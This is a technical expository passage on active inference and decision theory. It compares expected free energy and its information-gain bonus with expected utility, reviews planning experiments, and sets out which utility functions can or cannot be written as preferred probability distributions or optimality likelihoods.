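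A wide preferred distribution can also express tolerance. Gottwald and Braun suggest that it may describe a satisficing decision-maker, who accepts a wide range of outcomes instead of looking for the best. Someone who is comfortable in any room between 18 and 22 degrees has no reason to want the temperature to vary, but a matching agent with a uniform preference over that range would prefer a thermostat that drifted at random within it to one that held steady at 20 degrees. The same problem affects a distribution built from utilities. The courier's preferred distribution gives lateness a probability of 27 per cent only because being late is one unit worse than being on time and τ is 1, and neither the utility difference nor τ measures how often the courier wants to be late.

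## Can the value of information in active inference be written as expected utility?

The value of information in active inference is an expected utility only if the utility function can depend on what the agent believes or reports, as well as on what happens in the world. An ordinary expected utility maximiser also values information, but only as a means to better decisions. Expected free energy adds a separate bonus for information, so an agent that already plans around what it will learn can give up more for information than it gains from better decisions.

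### Two ways to value an answer

Suppose the courier is back at the two bridges but can no longer see which one is open and which is closed. Each is equally likely to be the open one. Choosing the open bridge has a utility of 1, and choosing the closed one has a utility of −1. Before choosing, the courier can ask a passer-by, who names the open bridge 75 per cent of the time.

Information gain measures how far, on average, the answer moves the courier's beliefs. For a hidden state s and an observation o, it is

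E_Q(o)[KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))]

where Q(s) is the belief before the observation and Q(s|o) the belief after it. This equals the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. The courier's entropy is 0.693 nats before asking. After the answer, one bridge has a probability of 0.75 and the entropy is 0.562, so the information gain is 0.131 nats.

Decision theorists instead measure the value of an answer by how much reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) traces this definition to Howard in 1966. For an imperfect source such as the passer-by, this instrumental value is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus that of the best decision without it. Without the answer, either bridge has an expected utility of 0. Following the advice gives 0.75 − 0.25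 = 0.5, so the answer's instrumental value is 0.5.

An answer can have positive information gain but no instrumental value. If the courier is 90 per cent sure of the left bridge, the passer-by's answer provides 0.049 nats. But even if the passer-by names the right-hand bridge, the left one remains more likely, at 75 per cent, so the courier goes left in either case. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) likewise point out that observations in planning algorithms can lead to very different beliefs that still support the same action, and they conclude that entropy alone cannot measure the value of information.

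Information gain also depends on which facts the modeller includes in the hidden state. Suppose the parcel contains one of ten equally likely items, and the hidden state includes which one. Opening the parcel then gives log 10 = 2.3 nats of information, none of it about the bridges. If utilities are counted in nats, opening the parcel and then taking the closed bridge scores 1.3, while leaving the parcel shut and taking the open bridge scores 1. The motive to open the parcel disappears if the modeller leaves its contents out of the state.

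### The T-maze

A standard test of information-seeking places an agent at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, and the agent does not know which is which. A cue at the foot of the maze shows where the reward is. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm after entering it.

Kuhn quotes Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, who wrote in a 2022 chapter that an expected utility agent "is indifferent about going to the cue location or remaining at the central location". He replies that such an agent compares whole plans, including plans that depend on what it sees. Entering an arm at random has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Going to the cue and then to the arm it indicates has a utility of 1, so the agent goes to the cue even without a bonus for information.

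The claimed indifference does hold for an agent that commits in advance to a fixed sequence of moves. "Cue, then left" and "wait, then left" both have an expected utility of 0, because the agent will go left whatever the cue shows. Information gain breaks this tie, since the cue provides 0.693 nats and waiting provides none. Once the agent has seen the cue, it can replan and enter the arm with the reward.

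But information gain does not explain why the agent should see the cue before entering an arm. Entering an arm at random is just as informative, because the reward or punishment reveals which arm is which. Seeing the cue first is better because the agent learns this while it can still use the information, and expected utility already includes that benefit.

In 2024, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues used a version of the maze in which the agent can leave an arm and collect rewards on both moves. A correct first guess earns 2 in total, while a wrong one earns 0 because the agent can correct its mistake. Visiting the cue first guarantees 1, so an agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between the two plans. Kuhn shows that an agent whose utility is the total reward raised to a power c prefers the cue whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.5, for example, visiting the cue has an expected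 utility of 1, compared with 0.71 for guessing. Both plans reveal where the reward is, so the agent prefers the cue because it is risk-averse, not because it values information.

### No utility function over outcomes fits

Suppose one guide always names the open bridge and another always names the closed one. If the courier knows which guide is speaking, either answer identifies the open bridge and provides 0.693 nats of information. If a hidden fair coin selects the guide, the answer provides no information.

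If a utility function assigns a number to each combination of open bridge and answer, the expected utility of a guide chosen by coin flip is the average of the two guides' expected utilities. Information gain is 0.693 for each guide, so the average is also 0.693, but the information gain for the guide chosen by coin flip is 0. No such utility function can therefore reproduce information gain.

A courier who cares only about deliveries would also pay for either guide and refuse to pay for the coin's choice. This is consistent with expected utility, because the guides matter to the courier only for the choices they make possible. Expected free energy includes an information bonus even when the information changes no choice, so the bonus cannot come from a utility function over deliveries.

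### Beliefs as outcomes

Information gain becomes an ordinary reward if we treat the agent's belief as part of its situation. The usual model for an agent that cannot see the state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A standard way to solve one is to treat the belief b, a probability for each possible state, as the state. The reward for an action is then its average reward across the possible states, weighted by b. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP, which adds a reward ρ(b) for the belief itself.

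Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, show that expected free energy fits this form. They start with problems like the two bridges, in which the agent can pay for observations and then makes one final choice, while the hidden state stays the same. Their agent uses the recursive planning of sophisticated inference, so it takes into account what it will believe after each observation. For an observation with cost c and information gain I(b), and a final choice with reward R, the expected free energies are

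G(observe) = c − I(b) + E[min G(b′)]

G(choose) = −E_b[R]

where b′ is the belief after the observation and the minimum is over the next actions. Writing V for −G gives

V(observe) = −c + I(b) + E[max V(b′)]

V(choose) = E_b[R]

This is the Bellman equation of a ρ-POMDP in which the agent receives a reward of I(b) for each observation and nothing extra for the final choice. Cooper and Velasquez conclude in Proposition 1 that minimising expected free energy and solving this ρ-POMDP give the same policy if the number of steps is finite and the agent does not discount the future. The proof is little more than the change of sign, because their version of expected free energy already has the form of a reward plus information gain.

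The result also covers agents that move between observations, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. For example, it applies to a medical scan but not to a biopsy, which removes some of the tissue.

In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) treats maximising information gain in a single decision as a special case of Bayesian decision theory, where the utility of an observation is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before it. The same observation can therefore have different utilities for agents with different beliefs. Gershman adds that an agent making a sequence of decisions also prefers information instrumentally, even if its utility function has no term for information gain.

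Putting the bonus in the reward changes how the agent values certainty. In an ordinary POMDP, free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that plans optimally. But Wei proves that the reward in expected free energy is concave in the belief, because an agent that already knows the answer has nothing left to learn. The passer-by's answer provides 0.131 nats at even odds and only 0.049 at 90 to 10. An agent may therefore favor uncertainty. For instance, it collects 0.693 nats each time it tosses a coin and looks at the result. Wei warns that this may distract the agent from its task.

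### Paying for an accurate report

Another construction needs no utility over private beliefs. The statistician José Bernardo described it in 1979. Suppose the courier must also report a probability for each bridge, and receives the logarithm of the probability reported for the bridge that turns out to be open. If the courier's belief is b and the report is q, the expected payment is

Σ b(s) log q(s) = −H(b) − KL(b ‖ q)

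The divergence is zero when q equals b, so an honest report is best and has an expected payment of −H(b). This is −0.693 without the passer-by's answer and averages −0.562 with it. The answer is therefore worth an extra 0.131, exactly the information gain, to someone who cares about the payment. Adding the 0.5 from the delivery gives 0.631.

All of this is ordinary expected utility. The utility function depends on the delivery, the report and the open bridge, all of which someone could check. The earlier argument against a utility function over outcomes does not apply, because the outcome now includes the report, which the courier writes after hearing the answer.

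If the hidden state stays the same, the information gains from successive questions add up to the total fall in entropy, so a single log score for the final report reproduces the whole information bonus, apart from a constant. Cooper and Velasquez's agent therefore plans like an expected utility maximiser that receives its usual rewards plus a log score for its belief at the moment of choosing. If the state changes between observations, each new belief has to be scored against the forecast from just before the observation.

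A reward for certainty and a reward for accuracy differ when the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the courier thinks the passer-by is right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 75 per cent. The answer lowers the entropy of the courier's beliefs by 0.637 nats, which looks like a large gain. But the true expected log score falls from −0.693 to −1.159, because the courier is very confident and wrong a quarter of the time.

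### A substitute for planning ahead

Wei explains why a bonus for information can help an agent that cares only about reward. He compares three planners that all update their beliefs as observations arrive. The Bayes-optimal planner maximises expected reward and accounts for everything it may learn later. The open-loop planner maximises expected reward as if it will never learn anything more, so it is indifferent to the cue in the T-maze. The active inference planner also plans open-loop but adds information gain to the reward.

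Wei then bounds how much reward the other two can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal planner. For the open-loop planner, the bound is

ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I/(1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and I is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy. The terms ε and C measure how far the planner's values and the situations it reaches differ from those of the Bayes-optimal planner. The information bonus lowers the bound by (C + 1) I/(1 − γ). Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy because the bonus makes up for some of the learning that the planner ignores.

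The improvement in the bound can be small. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bonus reduces the part of the bound that depends on I by about 1 per cent. The theorem also compares upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss.

The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. It assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, which is impossible with fewer than eight states, since identifying one of seven equally likely states provides only 1.95 nats. The theorem therefore does not cover the T-maze or the two bridges. It also assumes that the bonus does not make the planner's values a worse guide to the optimal actions, and that the preferences are strong enough for reward to outweigh the pursuit of information. Wei calls the assumptions about the policies conservative.

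The argument does not apply to sophisticated inference, which already plans around future observations. Without the information-gain bonus, such an agent would be Bayes-optimal for its preferences. Wei points out that adding the bonus breaks this equivalence, and asks whether the agent might acquire too much information at the expense of its task. In the example of the courier at the bridges, an agent that plans ahead already values the answer at its full 0.5, so the extra 0.131 can only distort its choice.

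### Is the weight derived or chosen?

Many exploration methods multiply information gain by a weight w and tune w for each task. Cooper and Velasquez claim that active inference makes this tuning unnecessary, and they describe the resulting utility as "derived rather than tuned". In expected free energy, preferences and information gain are both in nats, so w = 1.

Converting utility into nats still requires a temperature. Cooper and Velasquez use the rewards directly instead of a preferred distribution, which amounts to setting τ = 1 in whatever unit the rewards have. The table shows how much the courier would give up for the passer-by's answer with the payoffs in different units. The last column converts that amount back to the original scale, on which the payoffs are ±1.

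| Payoffs | Instrumental value | Information gain | Highest price | In original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 5 | 0.131 | 5.131 | 0.51 |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.631 | 0.63 |
| ±0.1 | 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.181 | 1.81 |

In every row, an expected utility maximiser would give up at most 0.5 in original units for the answer. With payoffs of ±0.1, the active inference agent would give up as much as 1.81 for the same answer, although even a perfectly reliable answer would raise its expected utility by only 1. If it gave up the full 1.81, its average result would be −1.31, which is worse than taking the closed bridge for certain.

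Wei shows that a weight of one in nats is equivalent to a weight of τ in units of utility, so the theory determines the weight only after someone has set the scale of the preferences.

Cooper and Velasquez consider changing only the unit of information. Measuring it in bits instead of nats would multiply the bonus by 1.44. They call this irrelevant in practice, because weights between 0.5 and 2 gave nearly the same reward in all their environments. Changing the unit of reward can have a much larger effect, since going from euros to cents multiplies every payoff by 100.

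Deriving expected free energy from a variational bound also involves a choice. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) derive it from an ordinary variational free energy only after adding "epistemic priors" to the model. One of these priors multiplies a plan's weight by the exponential of the entropy of its predicted states. Another multiplies it by the exponential of the negative entropy of the observations given the state. Raising these priors to the power w would multiply the corresponding entropy terms by w. The weight of one therefore comes from the form of the priors, which de Vries and colleagues chose to arrive at expected free energy.

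### Experiments with a weight of one

Cooper and Velasquez tested the weight in simulations where the agent knows how its environment works. In the Tiger problem, the agent listens at two doors and must avoid the one with a tiger behind it. In Diagnosis, it runs tests to identify one of four conditions, and in Bandit it inspects four options before picking one. In Tileworld, it can scan a grid to find a hidden target. In RockSample, a rover checks rocks from a distance and collects the good ones. In Inspection, the agent looks for faulty components, and the penalty for missing a fault is ten times the reward for finding one.

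The table gives the average reward over at least 1,000 simulated runs. Both agents search the same number of steps ahead, so they differ only in the information bonus.

| Environment | No bonus | Weight of one |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| Tileworld, 36 cells | −21.47 | −21.13 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 |
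| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 |
| Two-state testbed | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The bonus clearly raised the reward in Diagnosis, Bandit and RockSample. It made little difference in Tiger, where the agent can choose only one kind of observation. In the smaller Inspection problem it raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent, but the extra tests lowered the net reward.

The two-state testbed is the bridge problem with 0.1 deducted from the reward for each answer and more than one question allowed. With the bonus, the agent asked 5.55 questions on average instead of 3.22 and chose correctly 97.1 per cent of the time instead of 90.5, but it ended up with less reward. Cooper and Velasquez acknowledge that the agent explores too much, and advise against the method when a wrong choice loses about as much reward as a right one earns.

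Most of the gains come from problems in which the agent cannot search far enough ahead. On a Tileworld grid with 64 cells, the agent without the bonus searched two steps ahead and found the target 2.5 per cent of the time. The bonus raised this to 66.5 per cent. A single noisy scan barely narrows down the 64 possibilities, so an agent with a short search cannot tell that a series of scans would help. An agent that could search to the end would see this without a bonus, and no agent with a bonus could get more reward on average. The results therefore fit Wei's account of information gain as a substitute for planning ahead.

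The comparison with tuned weights is less informative. Cooper and Velasquez criticise tuned weights of 20 to 100 for causing too much exploration, but these weights maximise the success rate, not the reward. A weight of 5 earned more reward than a weight of 1 in the table's RockSample problem (20.82) and in the larger Inspection problem (−43.51). The bonus's advantage also depends on the discount factor. In Diagnosis, the bonus raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points without discounting and by 1.0 point at γ = 0.95, but lowered it by 1.6 points at γ = 0.90.

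Their broadest test used 100 random two-state problems. They counted a weight of one as near-optimal if its reward was within 5 per cent or 0.5 of the best, whichever margin was larger. A weight of one met this standard in 9 per cent of the problems with one step of lookahead, 22 per cent with two and 32 per cent with three. They emphasise that the share grows with lookahead, but even with three steps a weight of one falls short in about two thirds of the problems.

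Cooper and Velasquez also derive a formula for the lowest weight at which a single observation is worthwhile. They consider a weight of one a good choice whenever it is far above this threshold, but a weight above the minimum can still be too high. In the testbed, the formula gives a threshold of about −3.1, so the agent should observe even without a bonus, and a weight of one makes it observe too much. Their table lists the threshold as +0.60, which does not follow from the formula.

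The balance between reward and information also depends on the units of reward. Listening in the Tiger problem has a reward of −1, and the first listen provides 0.27 nats of information. If all the rewards were divided by 100, listening would have a reward of −0.01 but still provide 0.27 nats, so the agent would keep listening long after it had learned enough to choose a door.

### Why conditioning on success does not seek information

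Control as inference usually has no bonus for information, and its randomness does not make up for this. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a problem in which one unknown action gives a reward of either 2 or −2, while the others give 1 or slightly less. Soft Q-learning uses only the unknown action's average reward of 0, so it values that action the same as one that is certain to give 0, even though the unknown action might give 2 every time.

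With τ = 1, the agent tries the unknown action about 3.9 per cent of the time when there are ten actions and 0.37 per cent when there are a hundred. Lowering the temperature makes it try that action even less often, while raising it makes the agent try every other action more often too. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" over actions is generally not closely related to the probability that an action is the best, given what the agent has seen.

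Thompson sampling, an older method, uses that probability directly. Before each attempt, the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and takes the best action in that world. In the example, it tries the unknown action half the time until it learns the answer. Its average regret is 2, while the lowest possible is 1.5.

Information gain does not solve this problem by itself either. Trying the unknown action provides 0.693 nats of information, so an active inference agent that looks one step ahead scores it at 0 + 0.693 and prefers the safe action, which scores 1. But over 100 attempts, trying the unknown action first raises the expected total reward by 48.5. The instrumental value of what the agent learns grows with the number of times it can use it, while the information gain stays at 0.693 nats.

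The difference is larger when the agent needs several informative actions in a row. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 1/2^N, which is about one in a million for N = 20. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled to large grids, both with tables of values and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not.

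K-learning succeeds because it averages over the agent's beliefs only after taking the exponential, which preserves the uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that

V_K ≥ E[V*] + τ KL(p* ‖ π_K)

where V_K is the value that K-learning assigns to a state, V* is the true optimal value, π_K is K-learning's policy and p* gives the probability that each action is optimal. The divergence would be infinite if the policy never took an action that might be optimal. The bound rules this out, so K-learning eventually tries every such action.

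Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue extend this repair in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023). They work with the probability that a state and action lie on the optimal path, given the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Computing this probability exactly is intractable, so they derive a variational approximation and prove that the resulting policy still explores efficiently.

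## Which utility functions cannot be written as probabilities?

If there are finitely many outcomes, preferred distributions and optimality likelihoods can both express any finite utility function. If there are infinitely many, an optimality likelihood cannot express a utility function that has no upper bound, and a preferred distribution can only express one that falls without limit. A designer can remove both restrictions by using weights that need not be probabilities, but those weights no longer represent something an agent could believe. Active inference adds another restriction when an agent has preferences over both hidden states and observations, because the two sets of preferences must be consistent with how the agent's sensors relate states to observations.

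### A ceiling on reward

The optimality likelihood exp(r/τ) is a valid probability only if the reward r is never positive. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each paperclip it makes, and τ = 1. Making three paperclips would then be optimal with probability exp(3) ≈ 20.1, which is impossible. Control engineers rarely have this problem because they minimise costs. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* uses the likelihood exp(−cost), which is at most one if costs are never negative.

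Subtracting an upper bound from every reward makes them all zero or negative, as log probabilities must be. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this does not change the optimal policy, although it can if episodes vary in length. The reward does not have to reach its bound. For example, a reward of −1/(n+1) for n paperclips keeps rising but never reaches zero. If every paperclip adds the same amount, however, the reward has no upper bound to subtract.

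Even when a bound exists, the designer may not know it. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts the largest reward from each step's reward. To write the optimality of the whole future as a probability, it also subtracts the highest value of any state, which it notes is generally unknown. Finding this value would require solving much of the control problem. The value cancels if the agent only conditions on O = 1, but a method that also uses the probability of failure needs it.

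Exact conditioning is more restrictive than the variational version because its utility function is the probability of success, which lies between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips would give up one paperclip for a one-in-a-million chance of two million. If exact conditioning assigns success a probability of 0.01 with one paperclip and 0 with none, the agent would refuse to give up its paperclip for any gamble with less than a 1 per cent chance of winning, however large the prize. The variational version averages the reward itself, so the reward must have an upper bound but needs no lower one.

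### Preferences over infinitely many outcomes

The probabilities in a preferred distribution must sum to one. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such as every possible number of paperclips, their probabilities must shrink towards zero, so their logarithms must fall without limit. No such distribution can represent an agent that always wants more paperclips, because every positive number of paperclips would need a higher probability than having none, and infinitely many such probabilities add up to infinity. Nor can one represent an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes, because equal probabilities add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero.

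The table compares the two encodings for several utility functions over the number of paperclips n.

| Utility | Optimality likelihood | Preferred distribution |
|---|---|---|
| n (more is better, without limit) | No | No |
| −1/(n+1) (more is better, up to a limit) | Yes | No |
| 0 (indifference) | Yes | No |
| −n (fewer is better) | Yes | Yes |
| −log(n+1) (fewer is better, but less and less so) | Yes | Only if τ < 1 |

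In the last row, the preferred distribution is proportional to (n+1) raised to the power −1/τ. At τ = 0.5, the sum of these terms over n is finite, and zero paperclips has a probability of 0.61. At τ = 1, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Whether a preference has a preferred distribution can therefore depend on the temperature, even though the temperature makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser.

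A designer can restore the distribution by setting a maximum number of paperclips. With a utility of n, τ = 1 and a maximum of 10, the preferred probability of making ten paperclips is 63 per cent. Raising the maximum to 20 lowers this to 0.003 per cent, although the agent's preferences between gambles on up to ten paperclips stay the same. As the maximum grows, the probability of each count approaches zero, so there is no limiting distribution.

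### What remains if the weights need not sum to one

One way round the problem is to start from a base distribution P₀ and tilt it towards better outcomes:

P̃(o) ∝ P₀(o) exp(u(o)/τ)

*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) gives action probabilities this form, and the reference policy in a KL penalty plays the same role as P₀. Suppose P₀ gives zero paperclips a probability of 1/2, one paperclip 1/4, two 1/8 and so on. Christiano's mild paperclip enthusiast, for whom each extra paperclip makes a world 10 per cent more likely, then prefers a distribution that gives n paperclips a probability of 0.45 × 0.55ⁿ, which sums to one. His keener agent, for whom each extra paperclip doubles the probability, has no preferred distribution, because the doubling cancels the halving in P₀ and infinitely many counts with equal weight cannot sum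 to one.

A base distribution with thinner tails can handle the agent that cares more about paperclips. A Poisson distribution, for example, works for any utility proportional to the number of paperclips. But for any P₀ that covers infinitely many outcomes, some utility functions grow too fast. One is −τ log P₀(o), which cancels P₀ and gives every outcome equal weight.

The base distribution also changes the formula for the utility, which is now τ log(P̃(o)/P₀(o)) plus a constant. For the mild enthusiast, this utility rises by 0.095τ with each paperclip but P̃ falls, so an agent that maximised the average of log P̃ would make as few paperclips as possible. An indifferent agent's preferred distribution equals P₀.

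The other way to avoid the problem is to drop normalisation. Levine replaces the likelihood with a factor that equals exp(r) when O = 1 and has no upper limit. The value for O = 0 does not matter, because the agent always conditions on O = 1. He adds that one can also remove O and attach the factor directly to states and actions, a formulation he credits to Ziebart. Active inference can likewise drop Z, because it does not affect the ranking by expected log-preference.

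Without normalisation, exact conditioning still fails if the average weight of an action is infinite. Suppose a machine makes n paperclips with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, so that it makes two on average. At τ = 2, exact conditioning gives it a value of 3.09 paperclips, but at any temperature below about 1.44 the average of exp(n/τ) is infinite. At those temperatures, a second machine that always made twice as many paperclips as the first would have the same infinite score.

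This does not happen if the agent's forecast of the reward is a bell curve, because the curve's tails fall faster than the exponential rises. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, conditioning on optimality with the exponential raises the mean of such a forecast and leaves its variance unchanged. For a single reward at τ = 1, the mean of a forecast with variance 1 rises from 2 to 3.

These repairs weaken the claim that preferences are beliefs. On Friston's account, a creature's preferred outcomes are the ones in which it is typically found, so their probabilities have to sum to one. That account suits body temperature, which stays within a range, but not a wish for ever more paperclips. With a base distribution, P̃ is still a possible belief, but it shows what the agent wants only when compared with P₀. With unnormalised weights, one outcome can count for twice as much as another, but neither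 has a probability. The average logarithm of such weights is expected utility divided by τ. Millidge calls the optimality likelihood a "mathematical trick" for making a log-likelihood equal the reward. On that view, preferences don't have to be beliefs, so the repairs lose nothing.

### Outcomes with probability zero

A preferred probability of zero corresponds to a utility of minus infinity, which conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, if the chance of C is small enough.

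Suppose the courier's preferred distribution gives an on-time delivery probability 0.73, a late one 0.27 and a lost parcel zero. Certain lateness has a cross-entropy of 1.313. A van that is always on time except for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the parcel has an infinite cross-entropy, so the courier would prefer certain lateness. Because any chance of loss makes the score infinite, the score also can't distinguish small chances from large ones, as with the van and the bicycle at τ = 0. Yet even a courier who put avoiding loss above everything else would prefer the smaller chance.

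Replacing zero with a very small probability restores continuity, but it expresses a weaker aversion than it appears to. If a lost parcel has a preferred probability of one in a billion, its surprise is 20.7 nats, compared with 0.3 for an on-time delivery. The courier would accept up to a 4.9 per cent chance of losing the parcel to avoid being late.

The meaning of zero in an optimality likelihood depends on the method. The variational version takes the logarithm of the likelihood before averaging, so zero again means an infinitely bad outcome. Exact conditioning averages first, so zero is an ordinary utility at the bottom of the scale, as in Cooper's linear encoding. Suppose the success probabilities are 1 for an on-time delivery, 0.37 for a late one and 0 for a lost parcel. Under exact conditioning, the courier would accept up to a 63 per cent chance of losing the parcel to avoid being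 late.

### Hard and soft goals in a grid world

Modellers often put nearly all of the preferred probability on one state. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares such "hard" goals with "soft" ones, which spread the probability over several states according to their distance from the goal. The hard goals in the paper give the other states probabilities slightly above zero. The paper also tests goal shaping, which gives each time step its own preferred distribution so that the sequence traces a path to the goal.

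The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. They could see where they were but had to learn where each move led. Each plan contained four moves, and only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. Torresan and colleagues ran 10 agents for 200 episodes for each of the four combinations of preferences.

Goal shaping made the largest difference. With shaping and hard goals, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With shaping and soft goals, agents took longer to learn and some still failed occasionally in later episodes. Without shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth episode and then recovered, and at least 60 per cent of agents succeeded in most later episodes. In these unshaped runs, agents with soft goals spent 15 per cent of their time at the goal and agents with hard goals spent 14.2 per cent.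 This difference is too small to show that soft goals are better in general, especially with only ten agents of each kind.

Torresan and colleagues found that agents without shaping sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. They trace this to the divergence between forecast and preferred states, the same quantity that led the matching courier to take the bicycle. An agent that has rarely tried a plan spreads its forecast over many tiles, and this forecast is closer to a concentrated preferred distribution than a confident forecast of the wrong tile is.

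For example, suppose the goal tile has a preferred probability of 0.99 and the other eight tiles share the rest equally. A confident forecast of any other tile has a divergence of 6.7, while a forecast spread evenly over all nine has a divergence of 3.7. A successful plan spends three steps on other tiles before it reaches the goal, for a total of 20.1. A plan whose result is completely unknown has a divergence of 3.7 at each of its four steps, for a total of 15.0, so it ranks above the successful plan.

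The agents still succeeded fairly often because they chose each move by the standard method of adding up the probabilities of all plans that begin with it, and the successful plans usually had enough combined probability to favour a good move. Trying unfamiliar plans also taught the agents about the grid. The unshaped agents found all six routes, whereas those shaped with hard goals kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if a route became blocked, but they did not test this.

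Shaping also changes the utility function. All six routes solve the task equally well, but hard shaped preferences rank one of them far above the others. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying a preferred distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and compare soft goals to frequent rewards and hard goals to sparse rewards.

### Speed and travel time

For continuous outcomes such as speed, a preferred distribution assigns a density, a probability per unit, which depends on the variable used to describe the outcome. Suppose the courier has to drive 60 km at a steady speed between 20 and 60 km/h. A density that is flat over speed, and so seems to express indifference, is not flat over travel time. Speeds from 40 to 60 km/h make up half the range of speeds, but they produce journeys of 1 to 1.5 hours, a quarter of the range of times. The density over travel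 time t, in hours, is 1.5/t², so it is nine times as high at one hour as at three.

If we read the logarithm of this density as a utility, the courier prefers the fastest journey to the slowest by log 9, or 2.2τ. Starting with a flat density over travel time instead makes the slowest speed look best. An ordinary utility function doesn't have this problem, because it assigns the same number to 60 km/h and one hour, which describe the same journey. Converting kilometres per hour into miles per hour is also harmless, since it multiplies every density by the same factor and so only adds a constant to the logarithm.

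Dividing P̃ by a base density P₀ solves the problem, because changing the variable multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point and leaves their ratio unchanged. For the same reason, the change does not affect an agent that minimises the divergence between its forecast and its preferences. It does affect the common form of expected free energy, because it changes the expected log-preference but not the information gain.

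An optimality likelihood assigns each outcome a probability of success, not a density, so it also gives a journey the same value in either description. The prior over actions can still depend on the variable, as the entropy bonus does. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* sets the prior to one divided by the volume of the action set. If an action can be any real number, that volume is infinite and no uniform prior exists.

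### Preferences that fit the sensor

Sometimes an agent cannot observe the state it cares about. Suppose the courier leaves parcels at a depot and relies on a tracker to report whether they were delivered "on time" or "late". The tracker is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. The courier could have preferences over the actual deliveries or over the reports. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one preferred distribution covers both states and observations, the sensor restricts which preferences over observations are possible.

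Let x be the preferred probability that a parcel is really on time. If the preferred distribution uses the tracker's true accuracy, the preferred probability of an "on time" report is

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

This always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The preferred probabilities of the two reports can therefore differ by a factor of at most four, which limits the difference in utility to τ log 4, or 1.39τ. A less accurate tracker allows a smaller difference.

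| Accuracy of the tracker | Highest preferred probability of a report | Largest utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.41τ |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.39τ |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.94τ |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.60τ |
| 100% | 1 | No limit |

Champion and colleagues use a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time and preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two observations. Solving for the preferred probabilities of the two states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. Rescaling them does not help, because no other pair of numbers satisfies the equation. With more states, the preferred distribution over observations must be a weighted average of the distributions that the individual states produce. An observation's preferred probability therefore cannot exceed the highest probability that any single state gives it.

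The restriction also sets a minimum temperature. With the 80 per cent tracker, a utility difference of 1 between the two reports requires a τ of at least 0.72. Lowering the temperature brought the matching courier closer to maximising reward. The temperature can go below 0.72 for preferences over the deliveries themselves, but not for this fixed difference between reports.

Even permissible preferences can imply conflicting values for a delivery. At τ = 1, a difference of 1 between the reports requires x = 0.885, which makes an on-time delivery better than a late one by 2.04. But averaging the value of the reports over the tracker's errors makes it better by only 0.6. The first figure gives punctuality 3.4 times as much weight, relative to information gain, as the second.

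Whether the restriction applies depends on how the modeller defines expected free energy. Champion and colleagues compare four common formulations:

- The divergence of forecast observations from preferred ones, plus ambiguity.
- Minus the information gain, minus the expected log-preference over observations. This is equal to the first formulation.
- The divergence of forecast states from preferred ones, plus ambiguity.
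- Minus the entropy of the forecast states, minus the expected log-preference over states and observations together. This is equal to the third formulation when the preferred distribution uses the true sensor model.

An agent can use either of the first two with any preferences over observations, or the third with any preferences over states. The restriction appears when a derivation links the observation-based formulations to the state-based ones, because the derivation then needs a single preferred distribution over both observations and states. With that shared distribution, the state-based score is never lower than the observation-based one. Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference agents can use either kind of preference, but that one cannot generally convert directly between the two. A sensor that identifies every state without error removes the restriction. Control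 as inference avoids it by giving success its own variable, separate from the sensor.

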